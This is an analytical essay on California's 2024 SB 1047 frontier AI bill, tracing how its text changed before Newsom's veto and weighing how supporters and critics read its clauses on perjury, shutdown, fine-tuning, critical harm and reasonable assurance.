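# Should SB 1047 have been judged on its text or on worst-case readings of it?

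## What SB 1047 would have required and how its wording changed

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill about catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. It never took effect, so no prosecutor enforced it and no court interpreted it. People arguing about its effects in 2024 were predicting them from its text, which legislators amended ten times between February and August.

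The AI industry was divided over SB 1047. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, as Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored it. The California Chamber of Commerce led a list of trade associations against it.

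A few writers carried on much of the argument about how to read the bill. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supported the bill and accused critics of attacking provisions it did not contain. Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, opposed it and answered that he was reading the words as written. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI start-ups, also opposed it and made a legal case against its wording. By June the dispute had reached official documents. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 18 June, complained of "commentary, consternation, and misconception" and set out to correct the record.

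### What developers had to do

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to developers of "covered models", meaning models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (single steps of arithmetic) and cost over $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Fine-tuning an existing model (training it further on new data) also created a covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that training the most advanced models of the day had taken roughly a tenth of 10^26 operations.

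The duties all aimed at preventing "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other grave harms "of comparable severity". Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

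Before training began, the developer had to put cybersecurity protections in place and build the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and any derivatives (copies and modified versions) under the developer's control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol describing its protections, its testing procedure and the conditions under which it would order a shutdown. The developer had to make senior staff responsible for carrying out the protocol, publish a redacted copy and give the state Attorney General the full version on request.

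Before a developer released the model, or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the bill required the developer to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill prohibited release.

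The bill also set duties that lasted as long as the model stayed in use. It required a yearly independent audit of compliance from 2026, and an annual statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. It gave the developer 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work), if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Companies that operate large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill also protected employees from retaliation if they took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner.

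The Attorney General would have handled almost all enforcement, through civil suits. If a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. Those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the $100 million threshold, and ten times as much for a billion-dollar training run. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction and damages, including punitive damages. A developer who skipped an audit without causing such harm or risk could therefore have faced a court order but not these penalties.

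Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, said in *Guide to SB 1047* that the Attorney General could fine a developer who broke the rules, failed to use reasonable care and caused harm. The clause was slightly stricter, because it also allowed the fine for an imminent risk that had not yet hurt anyone.

### Numbers and words such as "reasonable"

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, specifies in advance what is allowed. A standard sets a general requirement, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and leaves someone to judge later whether the conduct met it. Rules are easy to predict but often suit unusual cases badly. Standards can be adapted to the case at hand, but people who must obey them learn the exact limits only when a regulator or court applies them.

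SB 1047 used both rules and standards. The thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million and the 72-hour deadline were rules, while "reasonable care", "unreasonable risk" and "appropriate" safeguards were standards. Some clauses mixed the two. The $100 million threshold was fixed, but it applied to the cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer", and the list of critical harms included both a dollar amount and harms of "comparable severity". A company could be more confident about whether it had a covered model than about whether a court would later find its precautions reasonable.

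The drafters narrowed that second question by naming four considerations for a court: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. All four were "relevant but not conclusive", so a good protocol would have helped a developer but not guaranteed protection from a lawsuit. The protocol also had to state its requirements objectively enough for a third party to check them. In effect, each developer would have written its own rules under a general standard, and the court would have judged both the rules and how well the developer followed them.

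### Eleven texts in seven months

LegiPlex, a service that tracks legislation, has a dated history of the bill from introduction to veto. Counting the amended versions, the bill had eleven successive texts. These were the main stages.

| Date in 2024 | Stage | Main content or change |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduction | Safety determination before training; a new state office, the Frontier Model Division |
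| 8 and 16 April | Senate amendments | Coverage by computing power or by comparable performance; the determination becomes a "limited duty exemption" |
| 21 May | Senate vote | Passage, 32–1 |
| 5 June | Wiener's amendments | $100 million cost test; a definition of "reasonable assurance" |
| 20 June | Assembly committee's amendments | No more exemption; narrower full shutdown; perjury and "reasonable assurance" remain |
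| 19 and 22 August | Assembly amendments | "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance"; no perjury clause; no Frontier Model Division |
| 28 and 29 August | Final votes | Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9 |
| 29 September | Veto | Newsom returns the bill unsigned |

The date of a criticism matters because the bill's wording changed, as one provision shows. According to the law firm Benesch's summary, the February text required a developer to test its model enough to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it had a hazardous capability, meaning the ability to enable one of the listed harms. The California Legislature's 8 April version required the developer to decide before training whether it could certify this. The 16 April version renamed the certificate a "limited duty exemption", because a model that had one was exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

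The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22 because a developer could not know what a model was capable of until it had trained the model, and could not train it until it knew. The Chamber was right that the timing made little sense, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed, remarking that developers had to assess a model "before it exists". But the bill did not prevent training altogether. In the California Legislature's text of 5 June, a developer "may" claim the exemption, and one who did not claim it could still train the model after meeting the full list of duties. From 20 June the objection no longer applied, because the committee's amendments had deleted the exemption.

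In June the bill required developers who sold access to their models to publish a uniform price schedule, and it required executives to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The August amendments also removed both requirements, so a critic who objected to either was describing the bill correctly in July but not in September. Supporters could make a similar mistake if they answered a June complaint by citing "reasonable care" as the bill's general test, because that wording was not added until August.

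Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the sponsoring groups, presented the August changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as concessions to industry, academic and open-source critics. Most were, and the final text matches his account of what was removed. But he also listed new burdens, including a duty to publish protocols and audit reports that developers would earlier have sent only to the state. Mandatory outside audits would also have started sooner, in 2026 under the final text rather than 2028 under the June amendments. A committee approved the August amendments on 15 August, but the Assembly did not write them into the bill until 19 August, so for four days people argued about a summary of wording that the public could not yet read.

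### How a California court would have read it

If Newsom had signed the bill, California's courts would have had the final say on its meaning. Under settled rules, judges start with the ordinary meaning of a law's words. If the words are clear, "the plain meaning of the language governs", according to the California Supreme Court's decision in *Lee v. Hanley* (2015), as quoted by the legal research company Alexi. If the words are ambiguous, judges may consider outside material, including the law's purpose and legislative history, and they choose the reading that best fits what the lawmakers apparently intended.

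Andreessen Horowitz cites an earlier case for this approach, the California Supreme Court's *Hoechst Celanese Corp. v. Franchise Tax Bd* (2001). A chemical company had taken back surplus money from its pension plan, and the court had to decide whether this was "business income" that several states could share for tax purposes. The case is relevant to the SB 1047 debate because its method of interpretation applies to any California statute.

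In *Ambiguity Times Three*, published in the Daily Journal, California Court of Appeal justice Michael Raphael (2025) explains that a statute is ambiguous only if its text permits more than one *reasonable* interpretation, a rule he takes from the state Supreme Court's decisions. His example is the sentence "I hate to see a person smoking", which could in principle describe someone on fire. Nobody would read it that way in most settings, and a meaning that is unreasonable in context does not make a statute ambiguous. Judges may also consider the law's evident purpose when deciding whether its text is ambiguous. A hostile reader therefore cannot create an ambiguity just by finding a second meaning in the dictionary.

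The June text of SB 1047 required developers to "refrain from" releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Assembly committee staff looked up the verb in Merriam-Webster, found a definition about keeping oneself from following a passing impulse, and concluded that the bill arguably did not ban release and required only that developers try their best. They replaced the phrase with a flat prohibition. A court would probably have read the original phrase as a prohibition anyway, since "shall refrain from" is an ordinary way to forbid something and the bill's purpose supported that reading. The staff's literal reading made the bill weaker than its author meant, whereas the public complaint was usually that literal readings made it harsher.

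Standards such as "reasonable care" raise a different difficulty. Lawyers know from negligence law that the phrase means the care a reasonable person would take in the circumstances, so it is not ambiguous in Raphael's sense. But they could not know in 2024 how a judge or jury would apply it to a developer whose model had helped someone attack a power grid. Committee reports and statements of purpose, which can settle which of two meanings a legislature had in mind, are much less useful for predicting how a standard will be applied.

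### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's use of cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system is used in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Finally, he objected that the approach was not based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

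Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, wanted "severe consequences for bad actors", and accepted that a California-only law might be justified.

In his veto message, Newsom did not object to "reasonable care" or "unreasonable risk" as vague, predict that an Attorney General would stretch the words, or warn that developers would give up lawful work for fear of how courts might read them. His point about basic functions concerns the bill's breadth, and the text gives it some support, since the duties applied to a model because of its size, regardless of its use. He did worry about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public, but he tied this to the choice of which models to cover. A veto message need not list all of a governor's reasons, so the omission does not show that the vagueness argument was weak or that it played no part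 in private. But critics who made that argument cannot count the veto as an official endorsement of it.

In a statement from his office, Senator Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He added that the veto left companies that build extremely powerful technology under no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

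## Three ways to read a bill, and which ones each side used

Anyone who predicted the effects of SB 1047 in 2024 had to go beyond the text and assume how officials and judges would apply it. Much of the quarrel over misreading arose because people made different assumptions and then described their predictions as what the bill "does".

Suppose a state bans driving faster than 65 miles an hour. A literal reading takes the words at their ordinary meaning and assumes that officials apply them as written, so a driver doing 66 gets a fine. An expected-enforcement reading predicts what police, prosecutors and courts would probably do, which on most roads is to ignore a driver doing 66. A worst-case reading looks for the most harmful way a hostile or overreaching official could apply the words, such as a sheriff who lets everyone else go at 66 but fines a newspaper editor who criticised him. All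 three readings can be true of the same law, and they conflict only when someone presents the worst case as a prediction of what the police will do.

A misstatement is a claim about a law that no wording in the version in question supports. The warning that the state is about to ban driving at 60 is a misstatement because it is false whatever we assume about the sheriff.

These categories are easy to keep apart when a law sets a numerical limit. Under a standard such as "reasonable speed", the reader has to start forecasting almost at once. One example is *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a post by a supporter in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten. Some critics thought that developers would have to prove their models safe, and the author granted that this would be nearly impossible "for a literal meaning of 'prove'". But the bill's phrase before August was "reasonable assurance", which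 he explained as having "jumped through the right number of hoops". He was correcting a misstatement when he pointed out that the bill did not demand proof, but his remark about hoops was a forecast, because only a court could have decided how many were enough.

### The February exchange

In the week that Wiener introduced the bill, Dean Ball published *California's Effort to Strangle AI* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He went through the text clause by clause, starting with the definitions, and argued mostly from quoted wording. He concluded that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". He also raised a worst-case reading as a possibility. The definition of a covered model included a paragraph about models that fell below "the relevant threshold" on some benchmark but had "similar general capability", and the bill never explained which threshold it meant.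 Ball allowed that this might be sloppy drafting, but added that "there's a world in which" the bill covered every general-purpose model.

Zvi Mowshowitz answered on 14 February in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* (2024). He called this kind of criticism a "maximalist anti-realist reading", which would hold only if the legislature changed nothing and everyone enforced the bill to the letter. ("Realist" here refers to legal realism, the view that law is best understood through what officials and courts actually do.) He argued that critics of such rules tend to assume that the state enforces its laws "reliably and without discretion", which he said would put everyone in jail within the week. Mowshowitz found the definition that puzzled Ball "clear as day". He read it as aimed at the frontier and thought that at most three existing models, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude, could plausibly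 qualify.

Ball replied the same week in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*. He accepted the description of his method but rejected the label. "I do not see a practicable alternative way of analyzing legislation," he wrote, and he suspected that most judges and lawyers would agree, especially about a new law on a subject with little case law. He argued that once a supporter grants that officials enforce laws unevenly, the issue becomes "whose discretion is decisive". Officials under both parties follow political currents, so a developer who counts on leniency depends on whoever holds office. Ball added that courts do narrow harsh laws, but only through litigation, which is slow and expensive enough to bankrupt a young company.

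So the bill's supporter appealed to how officials behave, while its critic appealed to the bill's wording. One might have expected the reverse, since supporters later often told critics to read the bill.

Ball's reading held up fairly well where he and Mowshowitz disagreed about the wording itself. Mowshowitz had written that he saw no rule imposing precautions before training, and Ball quoted one. It required a developer who could not first determine that a model was safe to meet a list of duties before training began, including not training at all while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Mowshowitz was wrong about the February text, though this looks like a slip in the heat of argument, since he had summarised those duties earlier in his own post. Ball, reading literally, also noticed a problem in the covered-model definition, which Mowshowitz, guided by the bill's purpose,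 had thought clear. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, acknowledged in a footnote that unintended wording had stayed in the definition, and by May the paragraph that baffled Ball was gone.

Ball also conceded that he should have written "new open-source foundation models". Most open models are modified versions of someone else's foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others build on), and the bill put its duties on the original developer. He found the definition ambiguous on whether a fine-tuned model counted as a derivative, but noted that he was not a lawyer and assumed for the sake of argument that Mowshowitz was right.

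### "Adversarial legal formalism"

Mowshowitz returned to the question of how to read a bill on 2 May in *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024), a long list of objections with his answers. In one section he considered whether people should interpret proposals through "adversarial legal formalism", where formalism means that officials should apply rules strictly as written. He was answering Jessica Taylor, a critic who thought the requirements were so strict that California would do better to drop the bill or ban training covered models outright. Mowshowitz thought she was reading the bill as if it belonged to a legal system without discretion. He found such a system appealing and said he would support moving towards it, but SB 1047 would be applied under the existing system, where he expected developers acting in good faith to be able to meet the standard of reasonable assurance.

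He made the "adversarial" charge against critics more generally. He wrote that many of them assume officials belong to "a cabal of my enemies", will use all their discretion destructively and in bad faith, and will enforce the letter of a law wherever this does harm but never where it would help. These critics also assume, he said, that the courts will not intervene.

This is a better objection than the one he made in February. Reading a bill literally is at least a consistent method, and a consistent literal reader has to give full weight to the clauses that protect developers. The reader Mowshowitz described in May takes some clauses literally and assumes hostile use of discretion in others, choosing whichever gives the worse result. Each of these readings may be plausible on its own, but the outcome requires all of them to hold together, which can be no more likely than the least likely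 one and is usually much less likely.

He still saw value in worst-case thinking. He called it "an excellent exercise" for anyone considering a new law to imagine a state that is "fully rooted" (hackers' slang for a machine under an intruder's complete control) and out to do no good, because doing so exposes loopholes, mistakes and chances for abuse. He also thought any honest estimate of a law's costs should include some regulatory capture and some failure to get what the drafters intended, but not "a fully maximal amount".

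Mowshowitz followed this advice in the same post, using a worst-case reading to find a flaw, a forecast to judge how serious it was, and an amendment to remove it. Several critics had noticed that, as the bill then stood, a model could undergo unlimited further training and still count as a derivative, which might leave the original developer responsible for someone else's work. Mowshowitz presumed that regulators and courts would not allow such an absurd result, but asked why anyone should take the chance. He proposed that a model stop counting as a derivative once its further training reached a quarter of the original computing power or 10^26 operations, whichever was lower. The final bill set a cut-off with different numbers.

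He also wanted some discretion in the law because people can follow the letter of a safety rule while defeating its purpose, and a rule that nobody may adjust would need to be "vastly more restrictive" to give the same protection. This argument is a problem for anyone who objects to both official judgment and heavy rules. Ball could partly answer it, since he supported reporting requirements for frontier models, and a duty to report facts leaves officials less to interpret than a duty to act reasonably.

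### Whether each position is consistent

In August, a reader commenting on Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* described a worst case in which Governor Newsom sees an image he dislikes, made with the chatbot Grok, and tells the Attorney General to use the bill to shut Grok down. The Attorney General would rely on the clause on "other grave harms" to public safety. Mowshowitz replied that he was confident the California Supreme Court would rule that the law "says what it says", and that he would happily bet on it.

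Six months earlier he had told Ball that the state does not enforce laws as written. The two statements are compatible if the text limits what courts will let officials do, and officials use their discretion to enforce less than that. Under a speed limit of 65, police may let a driver going 66 pass, but they cannot fine one going 60. On this view, the text protects developers, and officials usually allow them some leniency as well.

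That works for the bill's fixed numbers, but much less well for "reasonable care" or "comparable severity", whose outer limits are in dispute. Mowshowitz acknowledged this in the same guide, writing that reasonable care ultimately "means whatever judges and juries decide it means". He did not always treat the wording as a limit even where it was exact. If several companies split a fine-tuning job between them to stay under the threshold, he expected a court to ask "who are you kidding" and treat the threshold as crossed. That forecast is reasonable, since courts often disregard such schemes, but a supporter who relies on it cannot also tell worried critics that judges will go no further than the words. For an ambiguous clause, he needed a different answer. He sometimes gave one, either by arguing from the surrounding clauses about what the phrase must mean or by proposing to rewrite it.

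The reader also changed their story when offered a bet. Asked to put it in terms that someone could check, they dropped the court ruling and predicted that the state's new board would issue guidance encouraging models to censor "misinformation". Such guidance might still matter, but it would not shut down Grok.

Ball's position has a similar gap. He said in his rebuttal that he had not discussed the bill's overbroad definition of "artificial intelligence" because he suspected that courts would narrow it. That is a sensible expected-enforcement reading, although he saw no practicable alternative to reading the text as it stood. He also doubted that the perjury clause would stand, but he did not read it the same way, and he gave no principle for treating the two differently. He combined a forecast with a mere possibility when he described his method, saying he assumed that the law "will be,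 or at least could be," enforced roughly to its letter.

Ball did not always stick to the text, either. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill* (2024), an email that the blog Marginal Revolution published in April, he wrote that the bill's basic mechanism was to make developers "guarantee" that their models had no hazardous capability. The February text, in words Ball himself had quoted, required them to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of one, and by the start of May this had become "reasonable assurance". The paraphrase had some basis, since excluding a possibility is a demanding standard. But it left out "reasonably", the word that limited the duty, which is a serious omission in an argument that rests on the text as written.

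By August, Ball was mostly forecasting. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, he expected the new board's guidelines to become "de facto rules", called the courts unpredictable, and feared that the result would be "in essence, strict liability", or liability without fault. The amended bill required fault, namely a failure to take reasonable care. Ball presented these as fears and likelihoods, which is fair, but starting with the text gives his predictions no extra authority. They need the same kind of support as Mowshowitz's predictions of leniency, such as evidence of how agencies and courts have handled comparable laws.

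A legislature could take a consistent position close to Ball's and judge any grant of power by what its words permit, on the grounds that today's officials cannot bind their successors to be lenient. A critic who takes that view should write that the bill would *allow* the state to do harm, but Ball often wrote that the state *would* do it.

### Everyone claimed the text

Mowshowitz titles his close readings of legislation "RTFB", a rude abbreviation of "read the bill". *RTFB* (2024) covers AB 3211, a separate California bill on watermarking AI output. In it, he complained that people who called SB 1047 crazy were attacking "provisions not in the bill", and remarked that arguments over bills don't usually go this way. AB 3211 is a useful comparison because Ball warned about it and Mowshowitz agreed with him after reading it. In his August guide, Mowshowitz contrasted SB 1047's flexible standard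 with AB 3211's call for "99% reliable" watermarking. He read that figure literally, without suggesting that officials might be lenient with anyone who fell short. The difference is defensible, since a percentage leaves less room for judgment than the word "reasonable", but it does mean that he too could read a bill literally when he disliked it.

He did the same with a New York bill covering similar ground. *RTFB: The RAISE Act* (2025) sets out to establish exactly what the bill "would and would not do". By then he expected bad arguments, and he predicts in the post that industry lobbyists will follow "the usual playbooks".

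Critics other than Ball also argued from the bill's wording. *What policy makers need to know about AI*, which the AI company Answer.AI published in June 2024, used SB 1047 as a case study because the bill's actual impact was "very different" from what Wiener seemed to have in mind. This contrasts a literal reading of the bill with Wiener's intentions. If that gap was real, it mattered, because California judges turn to a law's purpose mainly when its words permit more than one reasonable meaning.

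Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the claim most formally, in a letter to Wiener from its chief legal officer dated 2 August, while the July wording was still current. Wiener had accused the firm of misleading people about the bill. The firm replied that his own legal claims were inconsistent with "a plain reading" of it and that its flaws were "evident from the text". A few pages later, the firm called the same text "troublingly vague" and "rife with ambiguities". A lawyer can hold both views about different clauses, but not about the same one, because a truly ambiguous clause has no plain reading.

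One of the firm's examples of vagueness was the definition of artificial intelligence, which Ball had left alone. In its letter, the firm warned that undefined terms such as "outputs" and "environments" created a strong possibility of covering "a wide array of ordinary tools". But the bill placed its safety duties on developers of covered models, and ordinary tools fell far below the computing and cost thresholds. Even if a court had read "environments" as broadly as possible, the maker of a spreadsheet would not have had to write a safety protocol.

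## Five disputed clauses compared with the bill's wording

Most of the accusations of misreading in the summer of 2024 concerned five clauses. Senator Wiener wrote to two of the bill's opponents, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, on 1 July, when the current version of the bill was the one amended on 20 June. Andreessen Horowitz replied on 2 August, when the 3 July version was current. The two versions were the same on most of the disputed points, and legislators changed all five clauses later in August.

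| Clause | Text of 3 July | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Perjury | Certificate of compliance "under penalty of perjury" | Statement of compliance, no perjury clause |
| Full shutdown | Applies to "a covered model" | Applies to "a covered model controlled by a developer" |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations | Must also cost over $10 million |
| Critical harm | Harm "caused or enabled" by a model | Harm "caused or materially enabled" by a model |
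| Safety standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |

### Perjury

The June and July versions of the bill required a senior officer of the developer to sign a certificate of compliance every year, and the company to file another within 30 days of first releasing a model, both under penalty of perjury. The yearly certificate had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them.

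Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, wrote in an opposition letter that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. Wiener (2024) called this "categorically false" in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction would not count. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published by the think tank two days before the veto, gives the same account of California law. Y Combinator's claim was a misstatement, because an executive who had failed to foresee a misuse could not have known that the certificate was false.

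Andreessen Horowitz had made a narrower claim, that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability". Wiener called that misleading, but it was literally true, since perjury is a crime. The firm's letter of 2 August, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), added that officers would have to swear to uncertain judgments and might face charges for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". The firm weakened this worst-case reading by acknowledging that perjury requires knowledge of the facts, since an officer who omits a danger because she thinks it remote has not sworn to anything she knows to be false.

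The firm also predicted, more believably, that lawyers would tell companies to list every imaginable risk, which would make the certificates less useful. It cited research on financial reporting, which found that beyond a certain point more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. But the firm was wrong to complain that developers would have to certify risks before their products were on the market, because the first certificate was due after release. The complaint would have applied to the older exemption certificate, which the Assembly committee had deleted in June.

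Mowshowitz argued in May that prosecutors rarely bring perjury cases. He cited 300 to 400 federal prosecutions a year, and nine convictions in California in 2022 for perjury, contempt and intimidation combined, with none in the Northern District. The California figure appears to be federal too, since the Northern District is a federal court district. County prosecutors and state courts would normally have handled a false certificate to a California agency, and these numbers don't include their cases. Brookings also called perjury charges rare, because intent is hard to prove, but gave no figures for the state courts.

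The August amendments removed the perjury clause but left in place the state's ordinary civil liability for lying in official documents. Brookings doubted that the change would make much practical difference.

### Full shutdown

Critics feared that the "kill switch" would end open-source AI, because a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot switch off other people's copies. Their fear had some basis in the wording that Mowshowitz quoted on 2 May, which defined full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies on computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person". The drafters presumably meant the developer, but every downloaded copy is in some person's possession. Mowshowitz answered that a drafter who wanted every copy stopped would have had no reason to mention custody or control. His reading is better, but Brookings went too far in writing that the earlier versions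 had "unambiguously" required developer control.

On 5 June, legislators replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. They also exempted models released under licences that were not individually negotiated, as is usual for open-source licences. The Chamber of Commerce complained that the exemption was hard to interpret. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then rewrote the definition as a list of three things to be stopped: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer".

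The missing words in the second item created a new ambiguity. Andreessen Horowitz argued that because the drafters limited only derivatives to those under the developer's control, the developer had to be able to stop every covered model, wherever it was. Courts often treat such a difference in wording as deliberate. But the bill also defined an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so a downloaded copy would come under the third item and its limit. If the second item had also covered downloaded copies, that limit would have had no effect on them.

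If a California court had found both readings reasonable, it could have turned to the committee's analysis, where staff wrote that developers needed to be able to shut down only models "they themselves control", so the supporters' reading would probably have won. Brookings was still right to call the point ambiguous. Wiener overstated the text's clarity when he wrote on 1 July that the amendment had made the limit "crystal clear". He did so again on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), which told Representative Zoe Lofgren that "the bill is clear".

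The August amendments narrowed the second item by adding "controlled by a developer". They also tightened the definition of a full shutdown by correcting an error. The June version had defined it as stopping "any" of the three items, so a developer who could halt only the training had arguably complied. The corrected wording, quoted in Mowshowitz's August guide, requires stopping "all" of them.

Andreessen Horowitz also warned that kill switches would work like back doors that hackers could exploit. The bill did not require developers to build a switch into the model. According to the Assembly committee, a developer could put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trains or runs the model.

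Fixing the definition still left some risk to open release. Brookings pointed out that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models at the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore find that a company had failed to take reasonable care by publishing a dangerous model's weights, so Wiener's claim that the bill did "nothing to stifle" open-source development was too strong.

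### Fine-tuning and start-ups

Wiener often told start-ups that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz replied that it covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". The firm was right that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, but the text did set a minimum amount of computing power, 3 × 10^25 operations, which the firm quoted in its next paragraph. Wiener had also described the bill's coverage more fully in his July letter, where he mentioned developers who used "massive amounts of compute" for fine-tuning.

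Even without a dollar limit, no small start-up would have crossed the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations by accident in 2024, according to a rough estimate. Nvidia's H100, then a standard chip for training AI, had a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, 3 × 10^25 operations would take about 21 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at $2 to $4 an hour would cost between $42 million and $83 million. The speed, efficiency and price are round-number assumptions, but the rental price would have had to fall below 50 cents an hour to bring the total under $10 million.

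The gap could have mattered later, however. Mowshowitz presumed that this much computing would cost less than $10 million by January 2027, a price drop of at least three-quarters on these assumptions. From that date, the Frontier Model Division could also have changed the fine-tuning threshold. The bill fixed the $100 million minimum for new models but gave no similar protection to companies that fine-tuned.

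There was reason to expect a lower threshold. Assembly committee staff noted that a model's behaviour can begin to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens (word fragments), whereas GPT-4's original training reportedly used 13 trillion. They doubted that the original developer could guarantee a model's safety after so much further training by others. Andreessen Horowitz exaggerated when it wrote that the Division would face "no requirements or guardrails", since the June amendments required the Division to follow the scientific literature and target the riskiest models. But the firm's worry about future fine-tuners was a reasonable forecast, and the permanent $10 million floor added in August dealt with it.

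The firm misstated the bill in its broadest claim, that "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way" would be subject to the law. The July text defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one past a computing-power threshold, and it gave that developer the safety duties. If a start-up adapted a model using less computing power than the threshold, the result was a derivative, and the original developer remained responsible for it.

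The firm also cited figures that did not measure what it claimed. It wrote that early-stage start-ups "routinely" spend over $100 million on training, but its evidence was that several had raised that much from investors. It named three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, including Llama 3.1, although that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model. A new model was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations, and Wiener had written in July that no publicly released model had reached that level.

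By then legislators had dealt with the more serious flaw from the spring, which was that the bill set no limit on how much a model could be retrained and still count as a derivative. The 5 June text set a cut-off at 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original, close to Mowshowitz's proposal, and two weeks later the committee replaced this with 3 × 10^25 operations.

### Critical harm

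Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in the spring that the definition of harm would catch almost any useful open model. The FBI had estimated total 2023 losses from internet crime at about $12.5 billion. If 5 percent of cybercriminals used the best open model available, he reasoned, it would contribute to $625 million of damage, above the bill's $500 million threshold. The state could then ban the model even if the criminals would have done as much damage without it.

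Pope's arithmetic is correct, but the example misstates the cyberattack clause. The spring text counted cyberattacks only if they hit critical infrastructure and the damage came from one incident or several related ones. The harm also had to be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The FBI's total covers internet crime in general, including many unrelated frauds against individuals.

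His last point was stronger. The bill compared a world with covered models to a world with none, so a developer could not defend itself by showing that criminals would otherwise have used a rival's equally capable model. Mowshowitz considered this one of the bill's two big drafting problems and proposed excluding models known to be safe from the comparison. The 5 June text did something similar by excluding models that qualified for an exemption.

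The committee then replaced the comparison with an exception for harm from publicly accessible information. Staff worried that the comparison would excuse the maker of a robot that stabbed people, because the maker could just as easily have used a knife. Developers therefore had less explicit protection against Pope's argument in July than when he made it, although the 3 July text excluded harms from combined software to which the model had not materially contributed. In August, legislators changed "enabled" to "materially enabled" throughout, which Mowshowitz took to require a significant contribution.

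Pope could also have relied on the catch-all clause, which in the spring covered "other threats to public safety and security" of comparable severity. Mowshowitz argued that $625 million of scattered fraud could not qualify, because if any $500 million loss were enough, the drafters would not have needed to specify critical infrastructure. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in this way. Still, the clause had no method for comparing different kinds of harm, so Pope's reading here would have been a worst-case reading of ambiguous words. Mowshowitz suggested adding that the harm must be acute and concentrated. By June the clause referred to "grave" threats, but it never included his limit.

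### Reasonable assurance

Many critics wrote that developers would have to prove or guarantee that their models were safe. Brookings cites a letter from Caltech researchers who called the task "virtually impossible", and a complaint by Fei-Fei Li, an AI scientist at Stanford, that coders would have to "predict every possible use of their model". From 5 June, the claim about proof was a misstatement, because the bill stated that "reasonable assurance" did "not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The developer also had to give assurance only that the model posed no *unreasonable* risk of critical harm, not that it was free of risk.

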